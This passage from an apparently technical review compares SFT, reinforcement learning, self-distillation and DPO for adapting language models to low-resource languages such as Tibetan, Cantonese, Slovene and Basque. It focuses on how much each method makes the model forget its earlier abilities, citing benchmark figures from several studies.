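| Chinese reading test | 44.20 | 45.10 |

In the translation experiment, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored five points higher on the Chinese reading test but translated worse by every measure. In the headline-writing experiment, the judge preferred its answers, but the two models did about equally well on the reading test. Nobody who reads Tibetan checked the judge's preferences. Neither experiment showed reinforcement learning doing clearly better on both the new task and the old one.

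SFT's large lead in translation may partly reflect imitation of the corpus, since the lead disappeared on another Tibetan task. After the researchers trained both translation models on 1,000 headlines, the overlap scores were almost equal (0.194 for the SFT model and 0.192 for the reinforcement learning model), and the reinforcement learning model scored slightly higher on meaning (0.569 against 0.546).

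### Is the tax really gone?

The paper's title describes language expansion "without Alignment Tax", and Zhang and colleagues report "near-zero forgetting". But their main results omit the starting model's score on the Chinese reading test, so the scores show that reinforcement learning preserved more than SFT did in translation, but not how much either model lost.

In a separate measurement that includes the starting model, both training methods made the model worse at predicting passages from the Chinese reading test. The starting model's loss was 2.61. Reinforcement learning raised it by 0.24 and SFT by 0.64, which makes perplexity about 28% and 90% higher, respectively. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the damage by more than half compared with SFT but did not eliminate it.

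The model trained with reinforcement learning also learned less, so we would expect it to forget less. After the initial SFT on 5,000 examples, the translation score was 0.40. Reinforcement learning raised it by 0.06, and SFT on all the data raised it by 0.21. A fairer test would stop SFT when the translation score reaches 0.45 and then compare the reading scores.

The training settings differed too. SFT made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while reinforcement learning made one pass with a rate 40 times lower. The two rates are not directly comparable because the methods compute their updates differently. But Marek and colleagues found that lower rates reduce forgetting even when the objective stays the same, so the reward may not be the only reason reinforcement learning forgot less.

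Part of the gap in reading scores could also come from differences in how the models phrased their answers rather than in comprehension. Scores on this test are usually the average of two figures, one for exact matches with the expected answer and one for partial overlap. If that is the case here, the translation models differed by about 7.5 points in exact matches but only 2.8 in overlap.

The direction of translation may also matter. The judge's instructions describe the source as a Tibetan text, which suggests that the models translated into Chinese. However, the researchers write that the language reward kept the answers in Tibetan. If the models wrote Chinese, SFT trained one of them to imitate tens of thousands of Chinese picture descriptions, which could explain why its Chinese reading score was lower after translation training than after headline training.

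Finally, Zhang and colleagues used a single Chinese reading test to measure the model's general abilities. They did not test conversation, coding, mathematics or refusals, the kinds of ability that full fine-tuning damaged in OLMo 2.

### Staying close to the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested the same idea more thoroughly, on tasks that do not involve a new language. It trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and compared the best trade-offs that SFT and reinforcement learning each reached across dozens of settings. With reinforcement learning, the model improved on the new task and its average score on six older tests barely changed. With SFT, it reached similar scores on the new task only by losing much more on the older tests. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models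 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Their explanation relies on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Suppose a model answers a request with a correct wording A 30% of the time, another correct wording B 10% of the time, and something wrong 60% of the time. If the training data contain only B, SFT pushes the model toward giving B every time. Reinforcement learning rewards both wordings, so the model can stop making mistakes and still produce A three times as often as B.

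| | A | B | Wrong | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Only B counts as correct | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |
| A and B both count | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |

The last row is the solution closest to the starting model among all those that make no mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to this solution, under assumptions that real neural networks do not fully meet.

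The researchers needed many training runs to test whether the divergence predicts forgetting, so they used a small image network. It first learned to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. Over hundreds of runs, the KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, regardless of the training method. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34 to 58%, even when the researchers put more emphasis on changes that mattered to the old task. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

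SFT could do even better than reinforcement learning with the right training data. For each digit, the researchers calculated the mix of correct labels closest to what the starting network already predicted. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

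Zhang and colleagues also measured KL divergence in their Tibetan study, and the averages were almost identical, at 0.0410 for reinforcement learning and 0.0404 for SFT. After only the initial 5,000 examples, the average was higher, at 0.0471. These figures neither support nor contradict *RL's Razor*, because they were measured on Chinese reading passages and the rule concerns divergence on the new task. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the models assign low probability, while the loss counts such tokens in full whenever they appear in the text. This may be why the reinforcement learning and SFT models had similar divergences but very different losses.

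### Training on the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, and they tried to isolate the reason. They trained four Llama and Qwen instruct models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on instruction following, the academic questions in MMLU, or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They then tested each model on the other two tasks and on mathematics and safety. For SFT, they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model.

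The table gives the gain on the new task and the average change on the other tests, in points.

| | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
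| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Conversation showed the same contrast. Llama's AlpacaEval score was 41.6 before training on Countdown, 0.0 after SFT, and 42.0 after reinforcement learning.

The researchers then removed parts of the reinforcement learning method. Dropping the penalty for drifting away from the starting model made little difference, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. When they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, the models usually learned less but still forgot little. They conclude that the protection comes mainly from on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced. These experiments suggest that the limits GRPO places on each update, which Zhang and colleagues partly credit, are not the main cause.

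To limit forgetting, the answers have to come from a recent version of the model. Models still forgot a lot when the researchers had the starting model write all the answers in advance and used the correct ones for SFT. Forgetting was mild or absent when the current model wrote new answers before each pass through the data. Generating answers once per pass is also more efficient than generating them at every step.

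In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about on-policy data in a different way. They compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two were on-policy and two were not, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods caused less forgetting, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in their smaller models, so the divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When the 1B Llama model learned MMLU, for example, SFT on the larger model's answers moved it farther from its starting point than SFT on its own early answers (48.4 against 39.3), yet it lost less on the other tests (28.9 points against 34.6). The correlation may be weaker because it pools three tasks on which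 the divergence has very different scales. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) analyzes a 3B Qwen model that learned to answer science questions and also finds that the divergence does not fully predict forgetting. In that experiment, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits, but the model learned the task more slowly.

Forgetting under SFT also depends on how closely the training answers resemble the model's own. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers generated by Qwen3 32B. Gemma 3 12B showed forgetting across a much broader range of tests than Qwen3 14B, which is from the same family as Qwen3 32B. Human-written text in Igbo or Tibetan is probably even further from what a model would write on its own.

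### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) question how much of the difference comes from on-policy training. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they argue that earlier researchers made SFT look worse than it is by choosing the settings that scored highest on the new task. They repeated several of the earlier experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches.

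In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B learned to use software tools. With the gentler settings, it scored one point lower on the new task but nine points higher on the old ones. The researchers also repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case of forgetting, in which Llama 3.1 8B had lost 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU. With gentler settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and caused essentially no loss on other tasks.

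Most of the forgetting at high learning rates again appeared in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or mathematics, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved predicted the forgetting, so a developer has to test old abilities to find good settings, but need not test all of them. For Qwen2.5 7B, three tests (MMLU, mathematics and refusals) led to the same settings as testing nine kinds of ability. A simple search that lowered the learning rate whenever the old scores fell by more than two points needed four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for two tasks and slightly worse ones for the third.

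These results weaken the claim that SFT inevitably causes forgetting. They also show the main flaw in the Tibetan comparison, which is that Zhang and colleagues report only one learning rate for SFT. A lower rate might have preserved as much Chinese as reinforcement learning did at the same translation score.

But low learning rates do not always work. Chen and colleagues tried one for SFT on the starting model's own answers, and the model never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. A low rate also worked badly in the Basque experiments. Joshi and colleagues did not test a new language or LoRA. They mostly trained a model to improve at tasks it could already attempt in English, whereas a model that barely knows Igbo has to change much more.

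### When there is nothing to reinforce

The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning. A model can learn from its own answers only if some are better than others. If all eight translations are nonsense and earn the same reward, none is above average, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with SFT.

In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in 17 African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo and Wolof. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and counted a test problem as solved if at least one of twelve attempts was right. The average share of problems solved hardly changed for any model. The 1.7B model, for example, solved 9.1% before training and 9.2% afterwards.

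Reinforcement learning may also stop protecting against forgetting when the new task is far from the old one. Chen and colleagues simulated training with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new curve to its target and left the old one in place, but when they put the target farther away, the training began to damage the old curve. The simulation is far simpler than a language model, but it is a reason not to assume that results from mathematics in English will hold for a language the model hardly knows.

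### Self-distillation

A model often gives a better answer when its prompt includes a worked solution. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this to train on example answers without a reward. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without seeing the example answer.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question and the example answer.
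3. At each token of the first copy's answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the first copy's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The training is on-policy because the model always learns from its own answers. The model also gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score to a whole answer.

In a test with Qwen2.5 7B, the starting model chose the right software tool 42% of the time, and the teacher chose it every time. The teacher's outputs were still much closer to the starting model's than an SFT-trained model's were (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26). On three new tasks, self-distillation scored higher than SFT, with little loss of old abilities.

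Self-distillation also taught the model new facts. The researchers took about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text on natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never seen, and generated questions and answers from it. The model answered 9% of the test questions completely correctly after continual pretraining, 80% after SFT on the generated questions, and 89% after self-distillation. Continual pretraining was at a disadvantage because it used only the articles, without any practice questions.

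Joshi and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT, using settings chosen to balance new and old abilities for each method. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average change on old tasks, in points.

| | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | +34.6 / −1.4 | +37.0 / −3.2 |
| Software tools | +28.5 / −2.7 | +28.5 / −2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | +23.3 / −9.9 | +26.7 / −5.4 |

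Self-distillation and SFT performed similarly on two tasks, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most three points on old abilities, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the exam and SFT gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, though it too caused severe forgetting at the highest rates.

It uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. It also depends on a teacher that can make good use of the example. With a 3B model, it did worse than SFT on the chemistry questions. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found it hard to use when the model had to write very differently, such as when teaching an ordinary model to write out its reasoning. Writing in a new language may be similar.

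Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving the teacher help in English. For example, one copy of the model receives a mathematics problem only in Hausa, while the teacher also receives the English version and an English solution. They needed only 500 problems, which they machine-translated into the 17 languages. The table shows the average share of test problems that each model solved in at least one of twelve attempts.

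| | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.1% | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.4% | 19.2% | 23.6% |

The gains varied widely between languages. The 8B model improved from 9.6% to 22.4% in Ewe but only from 3.6% to 4.0% in Igbo. Scores rose with the share of answers in the requested format, so better formatting may explain part of the improvement. These results concern mathematics in African languages and do not measure how much English ability the models kept.

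Self-distillation and reinforcement learning both need questions with reference answers or some other way to judge a response. Most of the text in a low-resource language has neither, but a model still has to learn the language's vocabulary and grammar from it. On-policy training is therefore more likely to follow continual pretraining or SFT than to replace it. The Greek team used it after SFT to restore the answer format.

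## What happens to the trade-off over a complete training pipeline?

A model usually goes through several kinds of training in sequence, and each can weaken abilities gained in earlier stages or restore abilities that those stages weakened. Cheng and colleagues tested CantoneseLLM v2 after every stage, so their results show where losses occurred and which were later reversed.

They started from two base models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B-A3B. The larger one is sparse, like the models in the Greek study, and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. Their benchmark, HKCanto-Eval, has five sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU in English, MMLU in Cantonese, Hong Kong culture, the Cantonese language, and academic and professional subjects. English therefore counts for one-fifth of the average.

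The table begins with the official instruct models that Alibaba made from the same two base models.

| | 8B average | 8B English | 30B average | 30B English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official instruct model | 67.4 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 86.7 |
| After continual pretraining and chat vector | 69.5 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 64.2 | 61.9 | 57.8 |
| After preference training | 59.2 | 69.2 | 64.2 | 73.7 |
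| After reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 73.9 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

### The lowest training loss did not give the best model

The text for continual pretraining totaled 784 million tokens. Only 5.4% was Cantonese from web crawls, while 27.5% was written Chinese from the web, 17.1% was web fiction, and 20.9% was English replay drawn from synthetic text published by NVIDIA. Training covered the whole collection about 2.8 times.

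The 8B base model's average rose from 63.1 to 65.1. The model gained about five points each on Hong Kong culture and the Cantonese language, and lost less than one point in English. The 30B model had less to gain, since it predicted Cantonese better before training. Cheng and colleagues trained it at eight learning rates, and the table shows four of them.

| Peak learning rate | Final training loss | Average | English MMLU | Cantonese MMLU | Culture |
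|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.83 | 67.69 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.000010 | 1.69 | 68.21 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| 0.000015 | 1.66 | 68.47 | 80.8 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| 0.000030 | 1.59 | 67.35 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 68.7 |
| 0.000050 | 1.52 | 67.65 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 69.1 |

The run with the lowest loss scored slightly below the starting model, while the best average score came from a run with a loss of 1.66. Training loss is misleading here because it measures only how well the model predicts its training text. At a high learning rate, the model fits that text more closely, including the wording of documents it has already seen once or twice. This lowers the loss but does not help the model answer questions. The model's old abilities affect the loss only through the English text, which makes up a fifth of the training text and cannot represent everything the model knew.

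The averages alone are weak evidence, because they differ by about one point and scores on the small Cantonese language test varied by several points between runs. The separate scores are more convincing. English, Cantonese MMLU and academic scores nearly all declined as the learning rate rose, while culture scores stayed between 67.9 and 69.1. The higher rates therefore reduced general knowledge without adding local knowledge.

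### Merging helped one model and hurt the other

Cheng and colleagues then added a chat vector to each model, which enabled it to follow instructions without further training. The 8B model scored 2.15 points higher than the official instruct model that supplied its vector, a relative gain of 3.18%. The 30B model scored 1.94 points lower than its corresponding instruct model, a relative loss of 2.55%.

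Most of the 30B model's loss was in English, where its score fell by six points. About 4% of its English answers had trouble ending, which could explain at most four of those points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the merged model may send English tokens to experts that Cantonese training had altered, but they did not test this.

The merged models also kept the reasoning patterns of their donor models. The 8B model reasoned in the simplified Chinese characters of mainland China when asked a question in Cantonese. The 30B model began in Cantonese and drifted into standard written Chinese. Multiple-choice scores do not reveal either problem.

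### Fine-tuning caused the largest losses

The next stage, SFT, was supposed to teach the models to reason in Cantonese and to translate between Cantonese and written Chinese. No collection of Cantonese reasoning existed, so the researchers had Google's Gemini models translate reasoning traces from English and Chinese. Training on the full set of 74,865 examples, which included these translations, lowered the 8B model's average by 20.5 points and the 30B model's by 12.5.

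The 30B model learned to reason more briefly. Over eight sample prompts, its traces shrank from 11,535 tokens to 1,266. The Cantonese traces in the training data were short, averaging 138 tokens for translation tasks and 699 for the rest, while traces in the two replay datasets averaged about 3,300 and 2,600. Some shortening was welcome, because the official model used almost 1,000 tokens on primary-school arithmetic, but the adapted model also shortened its reasoning on hard problems.

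On the benchmark, a quarter of the same model's answers ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens, usually because the model kept rechecking an answer it had already found. The share was 33.7% in English, where the model's score fell 23 points from its pre-SFT level of 80.7%. If all of those unfinished answers counted as wrong, the model got about 87% of the remaining English questions right. The questions it finished were probably easier, but most of the drop in English still seems to come from unfinished answers. Its score on Hong Kong culture fell by only about one point.

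The 8B model had a different fault. It left its reasoning empty in 64.5% of its outputs on 60,850 prompts. The researchers had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the training examples to preserve the official version's ability to answer with or without it. An empty trace is very easy to predict, so learning to produce one lowers the loss. The loss on held-out examples fell throughout SFT for both models and did not reveal either fault.

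Replay supplied 38% of the tokens at this stage but did not prevent the damage to the models' reasoning on the benchmark. It consisted of programming tasks and of questions in Japanese and four European languages paired with English reasoning. It may have protected other abilities.

### Preference training restored the format

Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to repair the reasoning. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The models wrote all the answers themselves, and a Gemini model scored them.

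The 8B model recovered half of what it had lost, and its reasoning was no longer empty on any of the eight sample prompts. The 30B model improved by 16 points in English, where the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%. Its scores on the other four tests either rose very little or fell slightly.

DPO also taught the models to write more even when told not to, because the researchers had favored longer answers when choosing the pairs. The benchmark asks for a single letter. The 30B model gave just the letter 99% of the time after merging, 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. On the questions about Hong Kong law, 29 of 84 answers no longer began with a letter that the scoring program could read. The scores after DPO therefore understate what the models know, by an unknown amount.

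### Making the language reward a multiplier

The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each answer, the reward was

R = m × g × (0.5 × r_task + 0.5 × r_aux)

Here r_task measures whether the answer is correct, and r_aux scores features such as the length of the reasoning. The format check g is 1 if the output opens with exactly one non-empty reasoning trace and 0 otherwise. The language factor m is 1 for Cantonese in traditional characters, 0.1 for standard written Chinese, and 0 if the text is mostly in the Latin alphabet. (For prompts that call for English or written Chinese, the target changes accordingly.)

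Suppose two answers pass the format check and have an r_aux of 1. A correct answer with reasoning in written Chinese earns 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1. A wrong answer with reasoning in Cantonese earns 1 × (0 + 0.5) = 0.5. The model therefore cannot make up for using the wrong language by being correct. It could in the Tibetan study, because Zhang and colleagues added the language reward to the other reward. Once all the answers are in Cantonese, their rewards differ mainly because of correctness.

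The researchers trained first on school mathematics, then on six kinds of task, including programming, science questions and instruction following. The 30B model's average rose to 73.16, within 1.20 points of the merged model, and it now reasoned in Cantonese. Its English score of 84.3 was higher than the merged model's and 2.4 points below the official model's. The 8B model recovered less, finishing 6.7 points below its merged version, with an English score 7.2 points below the official model's.

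In tests between the two rounds, the 30B model solved 63% of the mathematics problems in English but only 38% of the same problems in Cantonese. It had also developed something like the language lock in the Greek models, using Cantonese 87% of the time when told to answer mathematics problems in written Chinese.

### What the Cantonese pipeline gained

The finished models score worse than the official ones on the benchmarks. The 30B model scored lower on Cantonese MMLU (76.2 against 82.5) and on Hong Kong culture (65.1 against 68.7), although the culture test is small enough that the difference could be chance. But the models gained the ability to reason and write in Cantonese, which multiple-choice questions do not measure. The evidence for this gain is mostly the eight sample prompts and the automatic language checks that also served as the training reward. Cheng and colleagues report no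 comparison by Cantonese readers.

For the 30B model, SFT took 107 GPU-hours, while the DPO and reinforcement learning used to repair the damage took 1,371, plus about 775 for failed attempts. Not all of this compute went to repair, since reinforcement learning also taught the model to keep to Cantonese. The researchers do not report applying reinforcement learning directly to a merged model, so it is unclear whether SFT was worth the damage it caused. SFT might have been unavoidable for the 8B model, which did not reason in Cantonese after merging and so would have had few good examples to reinforce, whereas the 30B model at least began its reasoning in Cantonese.

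They also ran each post-merging stage only once per model, so small differences, including the 1.20 points between the final and merged 30B models, could come from the random seed.

### Slovene, with about 180 times as much text

Slovene has far more usable text than Cantonese. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (Vreš, Arčon and colleagues, 2026) describes GaMS3-12B, which was trained on about 140 billion tokens. It belongs to a family of Slovene models that the University of Ljubljana (2026) offers as a public chatbot and a free download.

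The researchers started from the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B and divided continual pretraining into three parts. The model first trained on 13 billion tokens of matching English and Slovene text, mostly Wikipedia articles that an earlier GaMS model had translated. It then trained on 101 billion tokens of general text, of which about 49% was Slovene, 28% was English, and 22% was Croatian, Bosnian or Serbian. The last part used 20 billion tokens of higher-quality text in longer passages. They included English to prevent forgetting, and the three related languages because earlier work had found that these improve a model's Slovene.

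Two rounds of SFT followed, with about 200,000 examples in total. During early work on the chat examples, the model answered English prompts in Slovene. The researchers had translated about 80,000 conversations into Slovene, so they added about 20,000 in English to preserve the model's ability to answer in English. They do not report how often the model answered in the wrong language before or after this change.

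This is the only evidence in the paper of what happened to the model's English. Vreš and colleagues give no English test scores for either Gemma 3 or GaMS3, so nobody can calculate the alignment tax from their results. The large share of English text may have kept the tax small, but that is a guess.

The Slovene results contain a possible sign of loss. GaMS3 did better than the official Gemma 3 12B instruct model on most Slovene tests, including hard science questions (52.7% against 45.1%). However, it solved fewer school mathematics problems in Slovene (68.9% against 74.3%) and scored lower on a test of truthfulness. Both of these tests put solved examples in the prompt, and Vreš and colleagues suspect that GaMS3 handles long prompts badly. Another possible reason is that GaMS3 started from the base model and never received Google's own instruction training. In that case, it would have learned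 less mathematics than the instruct model in the first place, rather than forgotten it.

On a public website where Slovene speakers compare answers from two unnamed models, GaMS3 won 61.2% of its decided comparisons against all opponents. The paper's summary mentions GPT-4o in the same sentence as this win rate of "over 60%", so it is easy to misread the figure as a win rate against GPT-4o. GPT-4o's own win rate was 59.0%, and Gemma 3 12B's was 42.6%. GaMS3 had only 95 votes, so chance alone could move its figure by about ten points either way, and the rates also depend on which models each one was compared with.

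GaMS3 translated better than Gemma overall but cut off its translations more often (1.8% against 0.2%). A later translation-only version was trained in steps much like the Cantonese ones. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Model Card for GaMS3-12B-GRPO-Translator*, the developers used DPO on about 1,500 of the model's own outputs to correct formatting errors, cut-off translations and failures to stop. They then trained the model with GRPO on 100,000 examples.

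### Seventeen ways to make a Basque model

The Cantonese and Slovene teams each followed one main training recipe. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, compared seventeen recipes for Basque, all based on Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the base model, a base model already trained on Basque, or the instruct model. They then trained each version in a single round on some mix of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions.

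The Basque text came to about 3.5 billion tokens. To produce the English instructions, the researchers gave Llama's instruct model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a request and then answered it. They used one million of these instructions, which the Basque-trained base model then translated into Basque. When the instruct model is the one being trained, the English versions serve as replay text that it wrote itself, as in Marek and colleagues' experiments.

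Sainz and colleagues tested the models on 14 sets of Basque questions and also recruited 1,680 Basque speakers, who compared pairs of answers and cast 12,890 votes. They converted the votes into a score for each model, where a lead of d points means an expected win rate of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons.

| Starting model and training | Basque tests | Basque speakers' votes | English mathematics | English story endings |
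|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, no training | 51.8 | 722 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Instruct model, Basque text | 62.7 | 942 | 68.4 | 83.3 |
| Instruct model, Basque text and Basque instructions | 63.7 | 1050 | 72.0 | 80.3 |
| Instruct model, Basque text and English instructions | 64.2 | 1038 | 81.2 | 76.3 |
| Instruct model, Basque text and both kinds of instructions | 64.2 | 1050 | 84.8 | 74.1 |
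| Base model, Basque text and both kinds of instructions | 61.2 | 1025 | 74.4 | 82.1 |

The best results came from training the instruct model on Basque text with both kinds of instructions. This model clearly beat the base model trained on the same mix on the Basque tests and in English mathematics, but its lead in the votes was only 25 points, which means winning about 52% of comparisons. Training the base model on Basque first and adding instructions later gave no advantage over doing both at once.

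Starting from the instruct model helped only when the training mix included instructions. When it was trained on Basque text alone, voters liked it less than any model that started from the base version and was trained on Basque text with instructions. This problem barely showed in the Basque tests, where adding both kinds of instructions raised the average by only 1.5 points, while the voters' score rose by 108.

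### How much English the Basque models lost

Training on Basque text alone lowered the instruct model's English mathematics score by 18.8 points, and adding both kinds of instructions recovered 16.4 of them. Spanish mathematics also fell from 78.8% to 61.2% and recovered to 72.8%, although none of the training targeted Spanish.

Sainz and colleagues ran four of the tests (reading, mathematics, MMLU and story endings) in Basque, English and Spanish. With the best mix, the average score on these four rose from 57.8 to 64.9 in Basque, a gain of 12%, and fell from 82.5 to 78.9 in English, a loss of 4%. They write that English instructions alone did the least harm to other languages, but by these scores the mix with both kinds of instructions did slightly less harm.

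Adding instructions also lowered some scores. On the story test, which asks which of two endings fits a short story, the English score hardly changed after training on Basque text alone but fell by nine points when the mix also included both kinds of instructions. A test of everyday physical knowledge showed a similar drop. The cause is unclear. Training on the model's own answers might be responsible, but the same data did not lower the base model's story score.

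Using a larger model reduced some of the losses. After the researchers trained the 70B instruct model on Basque text and English instructions, its Basque average rose from 67.6 to 76.5. Its English mathematics score stayed at 94.8%, but its score on story endings still fell by six points.

The safety test is too small to support a firm conclusion. After training on Basque text and English instructions, the 8B instruct model gave unsafe answers to 16% of dangerous English prompts, up from 4%, and to 24% of Basque ones, up from 8%. The 70B model improved in both languages. These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test had only 25 dangerous prompts per language. If so, the increase in English amounts to three prompts. Starting from the base model gave worse results in both languages (20% in English and 44% in Basque), so the instruct model probably kept some of its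 earlier safety training.

### Comparing the three projects

The table describes the 30B Cantonese model, the Slovene model, and the best 8B Basque mix.

| | Cantonese | Slovene | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3 base model, with a chat vector added later | Gemma 3 base model | Llama 3.1 instruct model |
| Raw text | 784 million tokens, 21% English | About 140 billion tokens, over a quarter English | About 3.5 billion tokens, all Basque |
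| Main loss reported | SFT: endless or very short reasoning | Chat training: Slovene answers to English prompts | Basque text alone: English mathematics fell by 19 points |
| Remedy | DPO, then reinforcement learning | 20,000 English conversations | Instructions in the same training run |
| English before and after | MMLU: 86.7 → 84.3 | Not reported | Four tests: 82.5 → 78.9 |

The English figures do not show which project preserved more of its model's English ability, because the projects used different tests and starting models. None of them measured open-ended conversation or programming in English, the areas where OLMo 2 had lost the most.

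In each project, the training data lacked good examples of something the model still had to do. The Cantonese data had few long traces in the target language, the early Slovene chat data had no English conversations, and the plain Basque text had no requests or answers. The amount of text does not explain where the problems appeared, since the Slovene team had about 180 times as much as the Cantonese team and both ran into trouble when they trained on requests and answers.

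Supplying such examples from the start took less compute than repairing the model later. Adding the English instructions to the Basque text increased an 8B training run from about 1,730 to 1,933 GPU-hours, or 12%, not counting the work of generating them. The two Cantonese stages after SFT used almost thirteen times as much compute as SFT itself. But the Basque team could generate the missing examples with the starting model, because it already answered English requests well. The Cantonese team needed long reasoning in Cantonese, which no open model could write.
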